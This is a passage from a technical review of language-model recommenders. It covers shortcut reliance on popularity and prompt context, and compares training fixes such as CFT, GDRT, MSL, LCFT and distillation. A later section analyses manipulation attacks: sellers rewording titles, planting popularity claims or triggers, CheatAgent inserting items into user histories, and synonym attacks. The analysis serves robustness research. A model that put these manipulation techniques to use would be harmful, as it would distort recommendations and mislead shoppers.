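|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.0219 | 0.0183 | 0.1864 | 0.1654 |
| Plus masked tokens | 0.0369 | 0.0271 | 0.1912 | 0.1782 |
| Plus masked items | 0.0461 | 0.0304 | 0.1976 | 0.1811 |
| Plus pairs | n/a | n/a | 0.2034 | 0.1844 |

The masking tasks more than doubled the larger model's retrieval score, raising it above TIGER's 0.0432. TIGER is a strong recommender that generates item codes and is not built on a pre-trained language model. The pairwise task helped only with ranking. For predicting whether a user would like an item, masking raised the larger model's AUC from 0.704 to 0.712 but lowered the smaller model's from 0.692 to 0.682.

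The large gain in retrieval may come from more training on the same purchases. Setting aside each user's last two purchases left about 128,800 in the toy data for training. But the retrieval task had only 30,761 examples, each with one purchase as the answer, so more than three-quarters of the purchases were never used as answers until the masking tasks were added. A fairer comparison would use a retrieval-only model trained to predict every purchase after each user's first.

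These results measure only accuracy. The masked items come from the same histories as the main task, so popular products are often the correct answer in both, and favoring them would help with both. The models also output item numbers instead of titles, so they could not learn the reliance on the beginnings of titles that Wang and colleagues measured.

Another set of tasks trained the model to answer questions about the items themselves. For example, the correct answer to a question about the brand of item I1014 was "Nike". On sports goods, Hit@10 was 0.0187 without these tasks and 0.0185 with them. Cao and colleagues suspect that noisy product descriptions explain the lack of improvement. The questions may also have added little because the history prompts already included the titles, which often name the brand and product type. In addition, learning an item's brand does not teach the model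 which users want it.

*Fine-grained Semantics Integration for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2026) applies this idea to recommenders that use item codes. It mixes the recommendation examples with tasks such as describing what products with a certain code token have in common. Pretraining does not teach a backbone what these codes mean, so it can learn more from these descriptions than from questions about items whose titles are already in its input.

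More tasks can also make a model worse. Cao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of P5 on five families of tasks, including writing explanations and summarising reviews. Its Hit@10 on toys was 0.0061, compared with 0.0121 for a smaller P5 trained only on retrieval. They suspect that the unrelated tasks interfered, although the two models also differed in other ways. Three backbones fine-tuned on *ITDR* (2025), a collection of recommendation tasks, did better with the full mix than with either of two task groups alone, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with a single group.

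### Multiple choice and the popularity cue

Huang, Jiang and Cheng (2026), in *Keep it Simple! A Multiple-Choice Task can Benefit Generative Recommendation*, extended the pairwise idea to longer lists. They trained TIGER to predict the next item from the history alone and also to pick it from a shuffled list of candidates. With ten candidates, NDCG@10 rose from 0.0213 to 0.0235 on scientific products and from 0.0205 to 0.0367 on Yelp businesses. Across four datasets, gains ranged from 4.9% to 79%.

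As with DPO, popularity can help to solve this added task if the developer draws the wrong answers evenly from the catalogue. Suppose the history is uninformative and the candidates are items i and j. If p is how often users choose an item and q is how often the developer draws it as a wrong answer, the probability that i is correct is

p(i) × q(j) / (p(i) × q(j) + p(j) × q(i))

If the developer draws wrong answers evenly, an item four times as popular as the other is correct 80% of the time. If the developer draws wrong answers in proportion to popularity, q equals p and the probability is 50%, so popularity no longer helps. Cao and colleagues drew wrong answers by popularity, but Huang and colleagues drew them evenly in their main experiments. Popularity, one of the easiest cues in the main task, therefore also helps in the task Huang and colleagues added.

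The next table shows TIGER's Hit@10 before and after adding the ten-candidate task, with test cases grouped by how popular the correct item was in training.

| Dataset | Popular | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific products | 0.0671 → 0.0741 | 0.0025 → 0.0037 | 0.0004 → 0.0004 |
| Musical instruments | 0.0796 → 0.0855 | 0.0028 → 0.0024 | 0.0007 → 0.0009 |
| Yelp | 0.0613 → 0.0768 | 0.0070 → 0.0354 | 0.0038 → 0.0432 |
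| MovieLens 1M | 0.3043 → 0.3209 | 0.1678 → 0.1770 | 0.0340 → 0.0340 |

On the two Amazon datasets, nearly all of the gain was on popular items, so there is little sign that the model relied less on popularity. On Yelp, however, Hit@10 for rare businesses rose more than elevenfold and ended up higher than for those of medium popularity. The model evidently learned something useful about rare businesses, but these figures do not show whether it also stopped recommending popular ones too often. Checking this would require comparing the items it recommends with those in users' histories, as DGU does.

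Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model comparing right and wrong answers. But accuracy also rose on several datasets, though usually by less, when the list contained only the correct item. In that version the model has nothing to compare and can copy the answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training or from seeing the correct item next to the history.

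They also report that the model's first choice was almost always one of the listed candidates. A model that picked candidates at random would do this too, so the result shows that the model learned the format but not that it learned to choose well.

### Learning from a conventional recommender

Kim and colleagues designed LLM-SRec to make better use of the order of purchases. It trains the layers around a frozen language model to imitate SASRec's representation of each user (distillation) instead of adding another question.

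Small trainable layers convert SASRec's vector for a user into a vector a, and the language model's vector for the same user into a vector b. The distillation loss is the average squared difference between a and b. The total also includes the ordinary recommendation loss and a uniformity loss:

L = L_recommendation + L_distill + L_uniform

The uniformity loss discourages the layers from giving every user the same vector, which would make a and b match perfectly but contain no information about anyone. This added term averages exp(−2d²) over pairs of users, where d is the distance between their vectors, separately for the a vectors and the b vectors. A pair contributes 1 if its vectors are identical and 0.14 if they are a distance of 1 apart.

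Kim and colleagues repeated their shuffling test with and without the added losses to see whether the losses make the model use more of the intended signal. Most studies of added objectives do not test this. The table gives NDCG@10 after training on real histories, with the change caused by shuffling in brackets.

| Training losses | Films | Electronics | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.3204 (−0.9%) | 0.2659 (−2.6%) | 0.2278 (−2.4%) |
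| Plus distillation | 0.3339 (−7.5%) | 0.2895 (−5.6%) | 0.3622 (−4.0%) |
| Plus distillation and uniformity | 0.3560 (−8.3%) | 0.3044 (−6.8%) | 0.3809 (−5.1%) |

Distillation made the model more accurate and more sensitive to order on all three datasets, and the same was true for scientific products. Of the four approaches, distillation provides the most direct evidence that an added objective changed how a model uses the history.

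Most of the accuracy gain on CDs did not depend on order, though. With shuffled training histories, the full method scored 0.3614, while the version without the two added losses scored 0.2224. This gain is about nine-tenths of the gain with real histories, compared with about two-thirds on electronics and about a quarter on films. SASRec's vectors also contain information about which items the same people buy, which may explain much of the improvement.

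A model could become more sensitive to order without relying any less on popularity or familiar wording. Distillation may also pass on SASRec's biases. Li, Li and colleagues found that the range of recommended products narrowed when they used SASRec's scores as a reward, although they trained a different model with a different method.

In a harder test, Kim and colleagues trained the models on electronics and tested them on scientific products and CDs. LLM-SRec had the highest Hit@10 of the six models, at 0.131 and 0.137, but random guessing among the 100 candidates would score 0.100. LLM-SRec reached 0.553 and 0.609 when trained on those categories, so very little of what it learned from electronics helped it with scientific products or CDs.

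## Do objectives aimed at the shortcut itself work better?

The added tasks supply knowledge about items and users, and any effect they have on shortcuts is a by-product. Counterfactual fine-tuning (CFT) instead rewards the model directly for using the history. GDRT, which Wang and colleagues developed to counter context bias, gives more weight to the tokens that the context predicts badly. Their experiments cast doubt on CFT, but CFT's developers and a third team got better results with it.

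### Rewarding the difference that the history makes

*Causality-Enhanced Behavior Sequence Modeling in LLMs for Personalized Recommendation* (Zhang, You et al., 2024) proposed counterfactual fine-tuning (CFT). It reports that BIGRec, the 2023 grounding method, recommended popular and unpopular Amazon items in similar proportions whether or not the prompt included a history. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the history, because two lists can have the same share of popular items with no items in common.

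CFT runs the model twice on each training example. The first prompt contains the user's history, and the second has the word "None" in its place. The method subtracts the second set of token scores from the first and trains the difference to predict the correct token:

L = L_SFT + λ × L_diff

L_diff = (1/Ω) × Σₜ ωₜ × ℓ( f(x_h, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − f(x₀, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ; yₜ )

The sum also runs over all training examples. Here f stands for the model's scores, x_h for the prompt with the history, and x₀ for the prompt without it. The loss ℓ is the usual cross-entropy, ωₜ is a weight for each token, and Ω is the sum of the weights.

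If f is the score before it is converted into a probability, subtracting scores amounts to dividing probabilities. Suppose "LeapFrog" has a probability of 0.06 with the history and 0.02 without it, while "LEGO" has 0.10 in both cases. The ratios are 3 for "LeapFrog" and 1 for "LEGO", so between these two tokens the subtraction gives "LeapFrog" 75%, although the model's ordinary prediction favours "LEGO".

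The token weights fall in a straight line from the start of the title to its end:

ωₜ = 1 − (1 − β) × (t − 1) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of tokens in the title and β is the weight of the last one. With four tokens and β = 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They decline because the history is less useful for predicting tokens once the title has begun. Zhang and colleagues report that even an untuned model, given only the preceding part of the title, gets the final tokens right 74% of the time on average, but the first token only 5% of the time. A linear decline is a crude approximation, because the token after a common beginning such as "LeapFrog" may be as uncertain as the first.

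The table shows NDCG@10 for BIGRec using a Qwen2 backbone with half a billion parameters. In the second row, the token weights apply only to the ordinary loss.

| Training | CDs | Games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0945 | 0.0434 | 0.0333 |
| Token weights only | 0.0961 | 0.0378 | 0.0338 |
| Difference loss only | 0.1028 | 0.0437 | 0.0330 |
| Full CFT | 0.1056 | 0.0451 | 0.0359 |

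Averaged over four metrics and the three datasets, CFT improved BIGRec by 9.8% and a second system, which uses the decoder from *Decoding Matters*, by 9.5%. The difference loss accounts for most of the gain on CDs, but on books it gave no improvement without the token weights. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the backbone, the average gain was 4.2% on CDs and 8.1% on books. The researchers did not repeat that test on games, where the gain with the first backbone was smallest.

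### What the difference loss can and cannot change

In the two-toy shop, the log-odds of toy A are b without a history and b + w × h with one. CFT subtracts the first from the second, which cancels b and leaves w × h. The value of w that best fits the training data is then 0.847, the same value plain SFT reached. So CFT leaves the finished model unchanged, and the model still recommends A to everyone.

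CFT makes the model learn the history weight w sooner. With λ = 0.1, the first gradient on w rises from 0.20 to 0.22, while the gradient on b stays at 0.30. This could help a large model whose training stops before it has learned to use the history fully. But the added loss can't make a weak history outweigh a cue that is more informative.

Unlike the logistic regression, a language model can learn a separate answer for prompts that contain no history, so it can lower the difference loss without using histories any better. Suppose the model starts to give A a probability of only 50% when there is no history, although A accounts for 80% of purchases. The difference now includes A's popularity as well as the signal from the history, and the added loss falls from 0.611 to 0.447, but users with a history get the same recommendations as before. The published algorithm doesn't hold the no-history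 prediction fixed, so this can happen during training.

Something like this may have happened on the book data, where the CFT model recommended many unpopular books when given no history. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reduced reliance on knowledge unrelated to the user's behaviour, but it could equally mean that training enlarged the difference by making the no-history prediction worse. Either way, a shop would need another method for new customers.

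CFT shifted the recommendations made with histories, which are more relevant here, from popular items towards less popular ones, as one would expect if the model used the history more. This is indirect evidence, since a model can recommend less popular items without matching them to the right users. Swapping in another user's history, as Yin and colleagues did, would directly test whether the model uses the history.

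### Applying the method to the order of purchases

*Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts CFT to make the model use the order of the items in a history. Its method, CETRec, adds a vector to every token of an item to mark the item's place in the history, so all five tokens of "Shawshank Redemption" get the same vector. The second prompt keeps the items but gives them all the earliest item's vector. As in CFT, the loss trains the difference between the predictions from the two prompts to match the correct answer.

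They describe the second prompt as containing no information about order. But the model still reads the titles in their original sequence, with its ordinary position information for each token. The difference therefore measures only the effect of the added vectors, not the whole effect of order.

The table gives NDCG@10 for Llama 3 8B, using the better of the two kinds of vector that Liu and colleagues tried.

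| Training | MovieLens | Steam | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0650 | 0.0596 | 0.0221 |
| Plus order vectors | 0.0781 | 0.0669 | 0.0626 |
| Plus difference loss | 0.0806 | 0.0690 | 0.0646 |

Most of the improvement comes from the order vectors. The difference loss adds only about 3% on each dataset.

To measure sensitivity to order, Liu and colleagues reversed the histories in the MovieLens test set. Performance changed least with ordinary fine-tuning, more with CFT and most with CETRec. The order vectors again had more effect than the difference loss. The other kind of vector made the model even more sensitive but less accurate, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0728, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that greater sensitivity does not always mean better recommendations. MovieLens also suits this test poorly because the order of its ratings partly reflects how the website collected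 them.

### Giving more weight to what the context cannot predict

GDRT (group distributionally robust optimisation-based tuning) adds no second loss. It changes how much each token counts in the main one. Wang and colleagues start by scoring each token of the correct titles without the history, as described earlier:

r(yₜ) = log P(yₜ | task, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A clustering algorithm then sorts the tokens into between two and ten groups with similar scores. During training, the model sees the full prompt, and the loss is a weighted sum of each group's average loss L(g):

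L_GDRT = Σ_g Q(g) × L(g), with Q(g) = exp(L(g)/τ) / Σ_g′ exp(L(g′)/τ)

These are the weights an opponent would choose to make the total loss as large as possible without moving too far from equal weights. A smaller τ lets the opponent move further. If two groups have losses of 0.5 and 2.0, their weights are 0.18 and 0.82 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.3, they are 0.007 and 0.993, so the model trains almost entirely on the harder group. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that accuracy rose and then fell as τ increased.

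Averaging within groups also gives each token in the smaller group more weight. If 90 of 100 title tokens are easy and 10 are hard, plain SFT weights every token equally. At τ = 1, with the losses above, a hard token counts about 40 times as much as an easy one.

GDRT has a much stronger effect than CFT in the two-toy shop. The context gives A 80% and B 20%, so the two toys fall into different groups. After plain SFT, the average loss is 0.21 when A is correct and 1.40 when B is correct. GDRT increases the weight on B until the two losses are equal, at b = 0 and w = 0.847 for any τ. The model then follows the history and scores 70% on the balanced test instead of 50%. But its score on data like the training data drops from 80% to 70%, because GDRT also removes the useful information that A is popular.

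### GDRT's results

Accuracy rose on the Amazon data. The table gives results for the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. DGU@5 measures the skew towards items that the context makes probable, so lower is better. *Decoding Matters* changes only the decoder, while *SPRec* uses DPO to reduce popularity bias.

| Method | NDCG@10, toys | NDCG@10, clothing | NDCG@10, books | DGU@5, toys | DGU@5, clothing | DGU@5, books |
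|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0158 | 0.0063 | 0.0103 | 0.612 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| *Decoding Matters* | 0.0160 | 0.0075 | 0.0112 | 0.572 | 0.407 | 0.424 |
| *SPRec* | 0.0175 | 0.0072 | 0.0071 | 0.720 | 0.544 | 0.548 |
| CFT | 0.0158 | 0.0068 | 0.0105 | 0.626 | 0.469 | 0.464 |
| GDRT | 0.0203 | 0.0096 | 0.0145 | 0.403 | 0.200 | 0.224 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 24.29% in NDCG@10 over the best competing method on each dataset, but absolute accuracy is still low. On toys, Hit@10 rose from 0.0330 with SFT to 0.0405, so the next toy was still missing from the model's top ten about 96% of the time. On books, Hit@10 rose only from 0.0228 to 0.0244, and most of the NDCG@10 gain came from ranking the correct book higher in the list.

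These datasets suit GDRT. The 20% of items that the context favours most accounted for only about 20% of the correct answers, so weakening the context's influence sacrificed little accuracy. The two-toy shop example suggests that GDRT could lower accuracy where the favoured items do sell best, but the experiments include no such dataset.

The fall in DGU is less independent evidence for GDRT than it looks. GDRT groups tokens by a no-history score and trains the model to perform evenly across the groups. Wang and colleagues then average the same kind of score to form the item groups that DGU uses to measure evenness. They do not specify whether one model's scores define the item groups for every method. If each model scores the items itself, the methods are compared on groups that contain different items.

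A second piece of evidence is that GDRT lowered the ratio of attribution on the task description to attribution on the history, compared with SFT. This ratio doesn't use the training groups, but it has the problems described earlier.

The improvement in accuracy could also have a simpler cause. GDRT reduces the weight of the near-certain tokens that make up most of a toy's title, so training focuses more on the choice between products. That would help even if SFT had never caused the model to neglect the history. Wang and colleagues' experiments with their earlier loss, MSL, help distinguish the two explanations.

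### Training only on valid tokens

In *MSL*, Wang and colleagues had shown that much of the SFT loss teaches the model to avoid titles outside the catalogue. Their masked softmax loss drops that part and compares the correct token only with the other tokens that could continue a real title:

L_MSL = − Σₜ log [ exp f(yₜ) / Σ_z exp f(z) ], where z runs over the valid tokens

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.02 and all valid tokens together have 0.05. The SFT loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91, while the MSL loss is −ln(0.02/0.05) = 0.92. The remaining 2.99 is the penalty for probability placed on invalid tokens, which the decoder rules out anyway.

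The researchers prove that the new loss is closer to what the ranking metric measures:

−log NDCG ≤ L_MSL ≤ L_SFT

For instance, a toy that ranks third can have at most a third of the probability shared among all toys, so its MSL loss is at least −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10. Its NDCG is 0.5, so its ranking error, measured as −ln NDCG, is about 0.69. Lowering the MSL loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the ranking error, and this bound is tighter than the one SFT provides.

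Because so few tokens remain in the comparison, the loss and its gradient can become very small. MSL compensates by rescaling the scores by a factor that depends on the average number of valid tokens. Across four datasets, it improved NDCG@10 by an average of 42.24% over the ordinary loss.

MSL does not target any shortcut, and it made the skew worse. The next table shows the results on toys when Wang and colleagues added GDRT to other methods. LLaRA is the recommender that also receives item vectors from SASRec.

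| Base method | NDCG@5 alone | NDCG@5 with GDRT | DGU@5 alone | DGU@5 with GDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0118 | 0.0152 | 0.612 | 0.403 |
| LLaRA | 0.0131 | 0.0168 | 0.649 | 0.425 |
| MSL | 0.0198 | 0.0253 | 0.716 | 0.270 |

MSL alone was more accurate than GDRT alone, although its recommendations were far more skewed. This is a reason to doubt that context bias is the main limit on these models' accuracy.

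The last row also shows that GDRT does more than reduce the weight of near-certain tokens. Under MSL, a token that is the only valid continuation has a probability of 1 and contributes no loss. Adding GDRT to MSL still raised NDCG@5 by 28%, so most of its benefit must come from positions where more than one token is valid. The model could be using the history better at those positions, or putting less emphasis on titles that are common in the training data.

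### Why the results for CFT differ

Wang and colleagues argue that CFT can increase the influence of the history without improving recommendations, and that setting λ too high substantially reduces accuracy. They also object that the developer has to set the strength of the effect by hand, although the best value varies between examples. Their final criticism is that the second prompt more than doubles the training time.

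The first criticism is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that a history event's influence barely predicts its usefulness. The second also applies partly to GDRT, since its developer has to choose τ and the number of groups. But unlike CFT, GDRT adjusts the weights during training.

Three teams have measured CFT's effect on accuracy. This table shows the change in NDCG@10 compared with ordinary fine-tuning in the same study, calculated from the published scores.

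| Study | Backbone | Change in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | CDs +11.7%, games +3.9%, books +7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | CDs +3.0%, books +4.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Toys 0.0%, clothing +7.9%, books +1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | MovieLens +6.3%, Steam +9.1%, LastFM +111% |

The disagreement is smaller than the criticisms suggest. CFT did not lower NDCG@10 in any of these comparisons, and even in the rivals' experiment it raised NDCG@10 by almost 8% on clothing. In that experiment, however, it lowered Hit@10 from 0.0330 to 0.0311 on toys, and slightly on books.

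Both teams had an interest in the outcome. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, although they used CFT's official code and say they did a fine-grained search of its settings. Liu and colleagues were presenting a new method built on CFT, and they work at the same university as some of CFT's developers. Their result on LastFM probably reflects an unusually poor baseline, since LLaRA also more than doubled the baseline's score.

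Backbone size doesn't explain the differences, because the largest model also benefited. The teams used different decoders, datasets and training lengths, and any of these could matter. The most plausible reading of all the results is a gain of a few per cent on most datasets.

### Asking the opposite question

In the Yes/No form, a model can reveal a shortcut by giving the same answer to opposite questions. In *Logit Space Constrained Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a fine-tuned model that answers "No" both when asked whether a user will like "The Good, The Bad and The Ugly" and when asked whether the same user will dislike it, which they call a hallucination. Both answers could be correct if the user were indifferent to the film, but the training data allow only two outcomes.

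Their method, LCFT, pairs each prompt with a reversed version. The history and the candidate stay the same, "like" becomes "dislike", and the correct answer switches. An added term rewards the model for giving different answers:

L = L_SFT − λ × D_KL( P(answer | like?) ‖ P(answer | dislike?) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

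LCFT raised TALLRec's AUC in all six tests with small training sets. With 64 examples, AUC rose from 0.675 to 0.716 on films and from 0.604 to 0.620 on books. LCFT also raised the AUC of CoLLM, which was trained on much more data, from 0.730 to 0.745 on MovieLens 1M and from 0.811 to 0.822 on Amazon books. Each figure is an average over five runs.

The divergence term may contribute little to the improvement. Deng and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.0001 or 0.00001. Suppose the model says "Yes" with a probability of 90% to the first question and 10% to the second. The divergence is then 1.76, so the added term is at most 0.00018, while the ordinary loss is 0.105 for each answer. Adding the reversed questions to the training data could have a larger effect, since they double the number of examples and force the model to use the question. The version without LCFT in the paper's comparison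 is ordinary fine-tuning, so it seems to lack both the divergence term and the reversed questions.

Some evidence suggests that the divergence term itself has an effect. When Deng and colleagues increased λ from 0 to 0.01 in runs with 16 training examples, AUC rose and then fell on both datasets. A clearer test would train both versions on the reversed questions and include the divergence term in only one.

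LCFT also targets a different problem from CFT and GDRT, because it makes the model more sensitive to the task description. A model could satisfy this objective without using the user's history, by answering "No" to every question about liking and "Yes" to every question about disliking. The higher AUC shows that the models did not do this, but it doesn't show how often they still give contradictory answers. The paper gives two example users but no overall rate of contradictions. Deng and colleagues also warn that pushing the answers apart can make the model overconfident, which AUC would not reveal because it depends only on the order of the scores.

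### Separating the cue inside the model

Singh trained a model for text classification on 10,000 examples, 99% of which contained the cue. The training penalised entanglement, the alignment between the model's internal directions for the label and for the cue, with a weight of 0.1. Every ten training steps, the method refits two probes, one for the label and one for the cue, and penalises the model if the properties they detect vary together.

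The table gives accuracy on test sentences without the cue or, for word overlap, on a balanced set. JTT (Just Train Twice) is an older method that trains a model, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with five times the weight on those examples.

| Cue | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entanglement penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
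| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty helped with capital letters and word overlap but not with the speaker label, for which entanglement was already close to zero. Singh concludes that developers can use entanglement to judge when the penalty is worth using. But JTT improved accuracy for the speaker label on both models, so there was room for improvement despite the low entanglement.

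The penalty's gains are exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, across two models and two very different tasks, and accuracy falls by exactly 0.2 points in the other two cases. Experiments rarely produce such uniform differences, so these results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

JTT gives extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong in a first round of training, and there were few of these when the cue was strong. On the reviews with capital letters, Llama got only seven of 10,000 examples wrong in that round. According to an appendix to the paper, JTT often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but the table shows this in only one of six cases.

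JTT would have the opposite problem with a recommender. Even a fine-tuned model rarely ranks the right toy first, so nearly every training example would count as an error and get the same extra weight. GDRT avoids this by comparing the average losses of groups.

To use the entanglement penalty, a developer would have to know the cue in advance and label examples for it. That would be easy for popularity, but harder for a cue that nobody has noticed yet. Removing popularity from the model's internal representation could also discard useful information, as GDRT does in the two-toy shop.

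### Which methods reduce reliance, and at what cost

GDRT has the best evidence that it reduces a language-model recommender's reliance on context. It lowered the attribution ratio and reduced DGU by 34% to 59% while improving accuracy, and it takes about as long to train as SFT. Its main risk is discarding context that does predict purchases. CFT and its variant for time order made models respond more to changes in the history, but both need a second prediction for every example. In Wang and colleagues' test, CFT left DGU almost unchanged.

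Targeting the shortcut has no clear advantage for accuracy alone. MSL beat GDRT on the toy data without reducing the skew. Cao and colleagues' masking tasks more than doubled their larger model's retrieval score, although from a different starting point. No study has trained the same backbone on the same purchases with both kinds of objective.

A fair comparison would also need a measure of how much a model relies on the user's history, one that none of the methods uses in training. Shuffling the history, as Kim and colleagues do, could test reliance on the order of purchases. Swapping in another user's history, as Yin and colleagues do, could test reliance on personal preferences in general. If GDRT makes a model use the history more, the swap should reduce accuracy more after GDRT than after plain SFT. An equal drop would mean that GDRT has only made the recommendations more varied.

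## Does less reliance on shortcuts make a model harder to attack?

GDRT reduced the skew towards titles that fit the context. This could also make a recommender harder to manipulate, but only if the model's score for an item depends on that cue, a seller can change the cue, and the change is large enough to move the item up many users' lists.

A simplified score shows where this reasoning can fail:

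score(u, i) = a × cue(i) + match(u, i)

Here a is the weight that the model gives to the cue, and match(u, i) is how well item i fits user u's history. A new title changes the score by

a × (change in cue) + (change in match)

Lowering *a* through training shrinks only the first term. A seller who falsely adds "LeapFrog" to a title gains through the second term, so lowering *a* does not reduce that gain.

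### Which cues can a seller change?

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning greatly raised the attribution of the task description relative to the history. But the platform writes the task description, and a seller cannot edit it. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) left changes to the prompt out of its experiments for this reason. So a model can depend heavily on a cue that an attacker cannot change.

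Other cues are easier to reach:

| Cue | What a seller would have to do |
|---|---|
| Wording of the task description | Break into the platform's system |
| Fit between a title and the task description | Reword the title |
| Title length and near-certain tokens | Shorten the title or add predictable words, depending on the decoder |
| Number of past purchases | Buy the product through fake accounts |
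| Items in a user's history | Lure the user into clicking, or rename an item the user already owns |
| A planted trigger | Learn the trigger and add it to the title |

Faking a product's sales is expensive, but anyone can claim that the product is popular. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes an attack that changes a product's exposure by adding sentences such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to its description. The same survey reports that language-model recommenders tend to favour text written by AI, and a seller can produce such text by having a chatbot rewrite the listing.

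### The attack that context bias predicts

If a model favours titles that fit the task description, a seller can exploit this by choosing words that are probable right after a request for a toy, whoever the customer is. Suppose the seller replaces a title's first word with one that is four times as probable when the model sees no history, and the rest of the title stays equally probable. For users without a history, the title's log-probability rises by ln 4 ≈ 1.386. In the two-toy shop, Toy A's popularity gave it an advantage of the same size, which was enough to rank it first for everyone.

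Wang and colleagues point out that context bias gives sellers this incentive, but they did not test it by rewriting titles. The closest thing to a test is PUDA, the attack by Zhao and colleagues. It imitates highly ranked titles, some of which may rank highly because they fit the context well. However, PUDA also imitates popular items and adds fake accounts, so its success can't be attributed to context bias. The model it attacked was much like those in which Wang and colleagues found the bias, yet synonyms and typos alone promoted the target items only slightly. Context bias evidently does not make a model respond strongly to every change in wording.

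The largest gains in exposure came from the title attacks by Zhang and colleagues on RecFormer, which cannot have context bias in this form. Its input was a list of the titles in the user's history, with no task description. It also scores items instead of writing out their titles, so there is no beginning of a title for it to over-rely on. RecFormer may rely on other cues, but if it had learned them from the shop's purchases, fine-tuning should have made it easier to attack. Instead, fine-tuning made it harder to attack.

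### Following the history creates another weakness

Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut can make it easier to attack. After plain SFT in the two-toy shop, the model gives toy A a probability of 90% if the history points to A and 63% if it points to B. An attacker who reverses the history signal lowers A's probability, but A remains the top recommendation. After GDRT removes the constant, the same attack lowers A's probability from 70% to 30%, and the top recommendation switches to B.

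The first model resists this attack only because it gives every user the same recommendation. Similarly, the distillation method of Kim and colleagues made a model use the order of purchases more, and shuffling the training histories then reduced its accuracy more than before. A shop would usually accept this weakness in exchange for better recommendations, but would then have to protect the histories.

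Attacking users' histories can be very effective. Ning and colleagues used CheatAgent to attack P5 by inserting items into these histories. On the LastFM music data, one inserted item lowered Hit@5 from 0.0404 to 0.0183. They note that sellers can influence a history with clickbait, such as an enticing picture that makes people click on a product they don't want.

### Could the weakness have another source?

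A model with many inputs may be easy to attack even if it relies heavily on none of them. Suppose a title has ten words, and replacing any one of them with a synonym raises or lowers the item's log-odds by 0.1. The effects of ten random replacements will mostly cancel out. But an attacker can test synonyms for each word and choose one that raises the log-odds. Ten such replacements add 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. No single word has much influence, so there is no obvious shortcut to remove.

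Ning and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Three randomly chosen items lowered Hit@5 on LastFM only from 0.0404 to 0.0376, while three chosen by CheatAgent lowered it to 0.0138. The results would also fit a model relying on one strong cue that random items seldom contain, so they don't rule out a shortcut. They suggest that accidental clicks on clickbait will usually do far less damage than an optimised attack.

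The number of possible changes is not the whole explanation, though. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) attacked text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. A film review had about 6¹⁰⁸ possible combinations on average, while the much shorter texts in natural language inference had only about 1,800. Yet under one of the attacks, an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT model was 40.7% accurate on the reviews and only 19.4% accurate on inference. The two tasks differ in other ways, but having short texts with few synonyms clearly did not protect the model.

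The vulnerability may also come from pre-training. Altered titles transferred between TALLRec and CoLLM, which share a backbone, but not between either of them and RecFormer. All three models recommended products from the same shop, so if RecFormer was also fine-tuned on the shop's purchase data, this is some evidence that cues in those data are not the source. Some titles altered to attack the other two models cut products' exposure in RecFormer by more than half, so Hou and colleagues' survey of generative recommendation is too broad in describing attack texts as transferable across models and tasks.

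Dong and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that pre-training gives a model general language features that withstand changes of wording, and that fine-tuning on a small dataset makes the model forget them. A pre-trained model could well contain both robust and fragile features, in which case the fine-tuned model's robustness depends on which ones the fine-tuning strengthens.

Part of the disagreement is about what "shortcut" means. If it covers any predictive feature that a small change can disrupt, then shortcuts cause these attacks by definition. Researchers can test the claim only for a specific cue that they can measure separately from the attack's success, such as the fit between title and task description.

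### Giving less weight to examples with a cue

Such tests need an intervention that weakens the cue. Most available experiments are older and come from text classification. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) studied Chinese question matching, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper called a word biased if it appeared in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those had the same label. The word for "handy", for instance, appeared in 35 examples, 33 of them labelled as matches. Biased words made up 27% of the vocabulary, and 41% of the training examples contained at least one.

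The models learned these examples faster than the other examples. LIME, a method that estimates each word's influence on a prediction, ranked biased words among the four most influential about 80% of the time on two test sets and 68% of the time on a third test set.

Their training method, Less-Learn-Shortcut, gives such examples less weight:

weight = 1 − β × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s is the average strength of the biased words in the example, and β sets the largest reduction. In its simplest form, a word's strength is the share of examples containing it that have the word's most common label, which is 0.94 for "handy". If strengths range from 0.80 to 1.00 and β is 0.5, an example whose only biased word is "handy" gets a weight of 0.65. The full method also accounts for the word's frequency.

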